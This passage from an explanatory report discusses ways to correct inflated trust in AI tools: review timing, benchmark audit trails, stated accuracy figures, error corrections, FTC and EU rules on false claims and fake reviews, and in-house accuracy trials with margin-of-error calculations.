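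A new version has few reviews at first. If 14 of its first 20 reviews are positive, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The keenest users may also be the first to try each version, so the early bias that Li and Hitt found in book ratings could return with every update. A site can hide the new score until the version has, say, 100 reviews. The site can check that the display works by measuring how long the rating takes to move after an update that changes the tool's measured reliability.

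Sites can also show readers how reviewers differ from other customers. In *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022) asked 136 people to choose three of nine London hotels using ratings and reviews. Half used an ordinary booking site. The others saw charts showing how experienced the reviewers were, how strongly positive or negative their reviews were, and which aspects of the hotel the reviews mentioned.

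People who saw the charts scored higher on a questionnaire about awareness of self-selection. When they explained their choices, 56% described weighing good and bad reviews together, compared with 29% of the others. But they took about 39 minutes, compared with 29 for the others, partly because they had a longer introduction and more questions.

A choice of hotel has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the charts made anyone's expectations more accurate. Zhu and colleagues avoided an explicit warning because they thought it might distract people from the decision, so a warning such as "Most users never post a review" needs its own test. A site could show it to a random half of visitors and ask all visitors how many of 100 tax questions the tool gets right. The warning works if it brings estimates closer to the measured figure, rather than just lowering them.

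### Publishing the results behind a score

A leaderboard can counter lucky scores by publishing the result of every variant a developer tested, as Singh and colleagues proposed. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions of the tax tool, a reader who sees all ten scores can average them and get close to the true 70%, instead of believing the lucky 75%.

For benchmarks, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would travel with the score and state:

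- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed;
- what the tests require that the task descriptions don't mention;
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

The second score would be especially useful to newcomers. In the earlier example of leaked questions, they would see 70% beside the inflated 76% and know to expect the lower score in their own work.

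Current practice falls well short of this. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings about the two SWE-bench tests but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't simply recalculate the scores without the broken ones. Companies also advertise results on private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, but it didn't say what the tasks were or how it checked them.

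The failures of the SWE-bench tests make a good case for audits, but they don't show that newcomers would read audit results or change their expectations. Publishing detailed notes on a task could also reveal its answer to future models. Benchmark makers can reduce that risk by keeping some tasks private and letting an independent auditor examine them. Developers might respond to a rule about variants by doing more of their testing in-house, where nobody else can count the attempts.

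The people who run a leaderboard can judge both measures by retesting models on new tasks a few months after launch. If the measures work, scores should fall less than they used to.

### Stating accuracy before first use

Developers can tell new users early on how often a system is right, so that they don't have to rely on hearsay. The statement should name the task, the version, the date and the number of tests. "The October version answered 140 of 200 yes-or-no tax questions correctly" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes", which is true whether a tool is wrong once a year or every day.

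Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this kind of statement. Participants read transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected guesses by GPT-4 so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Only some participants learned this figure before they decided.

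| AI's accuracy | Switched when not told | Switched when told | Change in people's accuracy when not told | Change when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 | +2 |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 | about +10 |

Those who weren't told expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. They therefore overestimated its accuracy by about 40 percentage points for the worst AI, 20 for the middle one and zero for the best. Disclosure reduced switching only where trust was inflated.

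It is less clear whether knowing the figure helped people with the worst AI. Both groups ended up with almost the same accuracy, 26% without the figure and 25% with it, but the group without it had made better initial guesses, so its accuracy had further to fall. With the middle AI, people who knew the figure ended up more accurate, at 44% compared with 38%.

Real users would get a less exact statement than the participants, who learned how often the AI was right on the same transcripts they had in front of them. A developer can only report past tests. Stated accuracy also had small effects in the experiments by Rechkemmer and Yin, where people could see how a model performed. The figures reflect people's expectations of AI in 2024, which may have changed since.

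A developer may also report accuracy only on the task its product does best. The tax tool could advertise 95% accuracy on simple questions about filing dates and leave users to assume the same of everything else. To test whether a statement about reliability makes newcomers' estimates more accurate, an assessor can show it to a random half of them, then compare both groups' estimates with the tool's measured reliability on several tasks, including some the statement doesn't mention.

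### Telling users about errors they missed

To learn from experience, users need to know which answers were wrong, and a statement shown before first use can't include that information. When the developer of the tax tool discovers a wrong answer, it can send a correction to everyone who received it. It can also recheck a random sample of past answers each month and report the number of mistakes.

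Corrections would also make reviews more accurate. If they raised the share of errors that users notice from one in ten to half, the reliability users report would fall from 97% to 85%, closer to the true 70%.

Corrections help only if they arrive before users act on the answer, and preferably before they post a review. Users who hear only about mistakes may also forget how many answers were right, so the monthly report should give the number of answers checked and the number wrong, such as "we rechecked 200 answers and 60 were wrong". The developer can then ask users what share of answers they think are right, and see whether their estimates are getting closer to 70%.

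### Avoiding too little trust

Any measure that lowers everyone's trust by the same amount will harm the users of good systems. Suppose people expect every tax tool to be right 90% of the time, and a general warning lowers that to 70%. The warning makes expectations accurate for people whose tool is right 70% of the time, but people whose tool is right 95% of the time now underestimate it by 25 points instead of 5.

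Even an accurate error rate can put people off a useful tool. "Wrong 30% of the time" sounds bad, but a user who gets only half the answers right on her own would do better following the tool than ignoring it. Reporting the tool's accuracy alongside how well people do without it makes this comparison easier.

Disclosure did not detectably reduce reliance on the best AI in the lie-detection experiment. However, none of the three AIs was better than people expected, so Bhattacharya and colleagues couldn't test whether an accurate figure also raises trust that is too low. Anyone testing a way to reduce inflated trust should count the right answers that users reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. If rejections of right answers rise by more than acceptances of wrong ones fall, the method is probably doing more harm than good.

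### Enforcing rules on claims and reviews

Regulators can stop some exaggerated claims at the source. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices.

The FTC's case against Workado concerned an accuracy claim. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent tests on general-purpose content found it 53% accurate, according to the National Law Review. Anyone who believed the advertisement would have overestimated the tool's accuracy on such content by 45 percentage points. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

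The FTC has approved a final order that bans Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order and file compliance reports for four years. The emails should reach more customers with the correction than a news story would, but they won't reach people who heard about the detector from those customers. Workado paid no fine, according to the law firm Benesch.

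Cases about AI claims have continued since then. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). But it set aside an earlier order against Rytr in December 2025, and the largest judgments have concerned promised earnings rather than accuracy, according to the trade site Everything-PR (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do but brings fewer cases over their actual capabilities. A company that advertises a false accuracy figure is therefore more likely to face FTC action than one that sells an unreliable tool and says little about it.

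A separate US rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024, along with reviews that misrepresent someone's experience and those by insiders who don't disclose their connection. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the first public enforcement came in December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. The conduct in question included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters were not findings of liability, but later penalties could reach $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

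Hiding bad reviews can inflate a rating as much as inventing good ones. In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over FTC allegations about its reviews, delivery times and suppliers. The order would forbid Shein to suppress negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, and the settlement was still a proposal in early December (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). The payment covers all the allegations, so it doesn't show what suppressing reviews alone would cost a company.

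EU rules have also prohibited fake reviews since 2022, and they require traders that show reviews to say whether and how they check that the reviewers used the product. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews too, and the competition authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act goes beyond advertising by requiring makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include some used for hiring and credit decisions, but not most general chatbots.

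None of these rules corrects reviews by honest people who missed a tool's errors. Enforcement could also lead companies to replace figures with vague praise such as "remarkably accurate", which is harder to disprove and tells newcomers less. A regulator can check for this by collecting a sample of advertisements each year, counting how many give an accuracy figure, and having independent testers measure some of the products. Fines and settlements show that the regulator is active, but they don't show whether newcomers' expectations have become more realistic.

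### Running a trial before opinions spread

Before adopting a tool, an organisation can run its own trial to see how often the tool is right. The trial should come before colleagues start recommending the tool or complaining about it, because early opinions can influence both people's estimates of its accuracy and how they judge its answers.

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the organisation's recent work, all with known right answers that the tool can't look up.
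2. Ask each future user to write down, without discussing it, how many of the 50 the tool will get right.
3. Run the tasks through the version that people will use, with the same settings.
4. Have someone mark the outputs against the known answers. If possible, she should not know which tool produced them.
5. Tell everyone the score, the margin of error and the kinds of task that went wrong.
6. Repeat the trial after every major update, with new tasks.

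Suppose an accounting firm tests the tax tool and it gets 35 of 50 questions right. The usual formula for the margin of error, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks, gives

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.127

The tool's reliability on this work is therefore probably between 57% and 83%. If the staff had expected 45 right answers on average, their trust was inflated by about 20 points.

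Fifty tasks are enough to expose a badly inflated reputation. A tool that is right 90% of the time would get 35 or fewer of them right less than once in 10,000 trials. But a tool that is right 80% of the time would do so in about 6% of trials, so fifty tasks can't reliably distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a tool that is wrong 6% of the time has almost a 5% chance of getting all 50 right.

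The result should change what people believe, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a newcomer starts at 90% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 answers. By Bayes' rule, she should drop to about 76% after hearing the score. If she moves only half as far as she should, like the average participant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, she will end at 83%. Letting her mark some of the answers herself may make the result more convincing.

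The trial's main drawback is that it takes a little over eight hours, if each answer takes ten minutes to mark. The score can also mislead later users if people repeat "it's right 70% of the time" without mentioning the task or the version. The organisation can prevent this by keeping the full result where new staff will see it. Showing who checked the answers might also encourage others to check, as visible checks did in Biswas's simulation.

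Three months later, the organisation can ask new staff, before they first use the tool, how many answers in 50 they expect it to get right. It can also include a few answers known to be wrong in their test tasks. If new staff expect about 35 right answers but still accept most of the wrong ones, the trial has corrected their trust in the tool but not their reliance on it, and the organisation needs a rule about checking answers.
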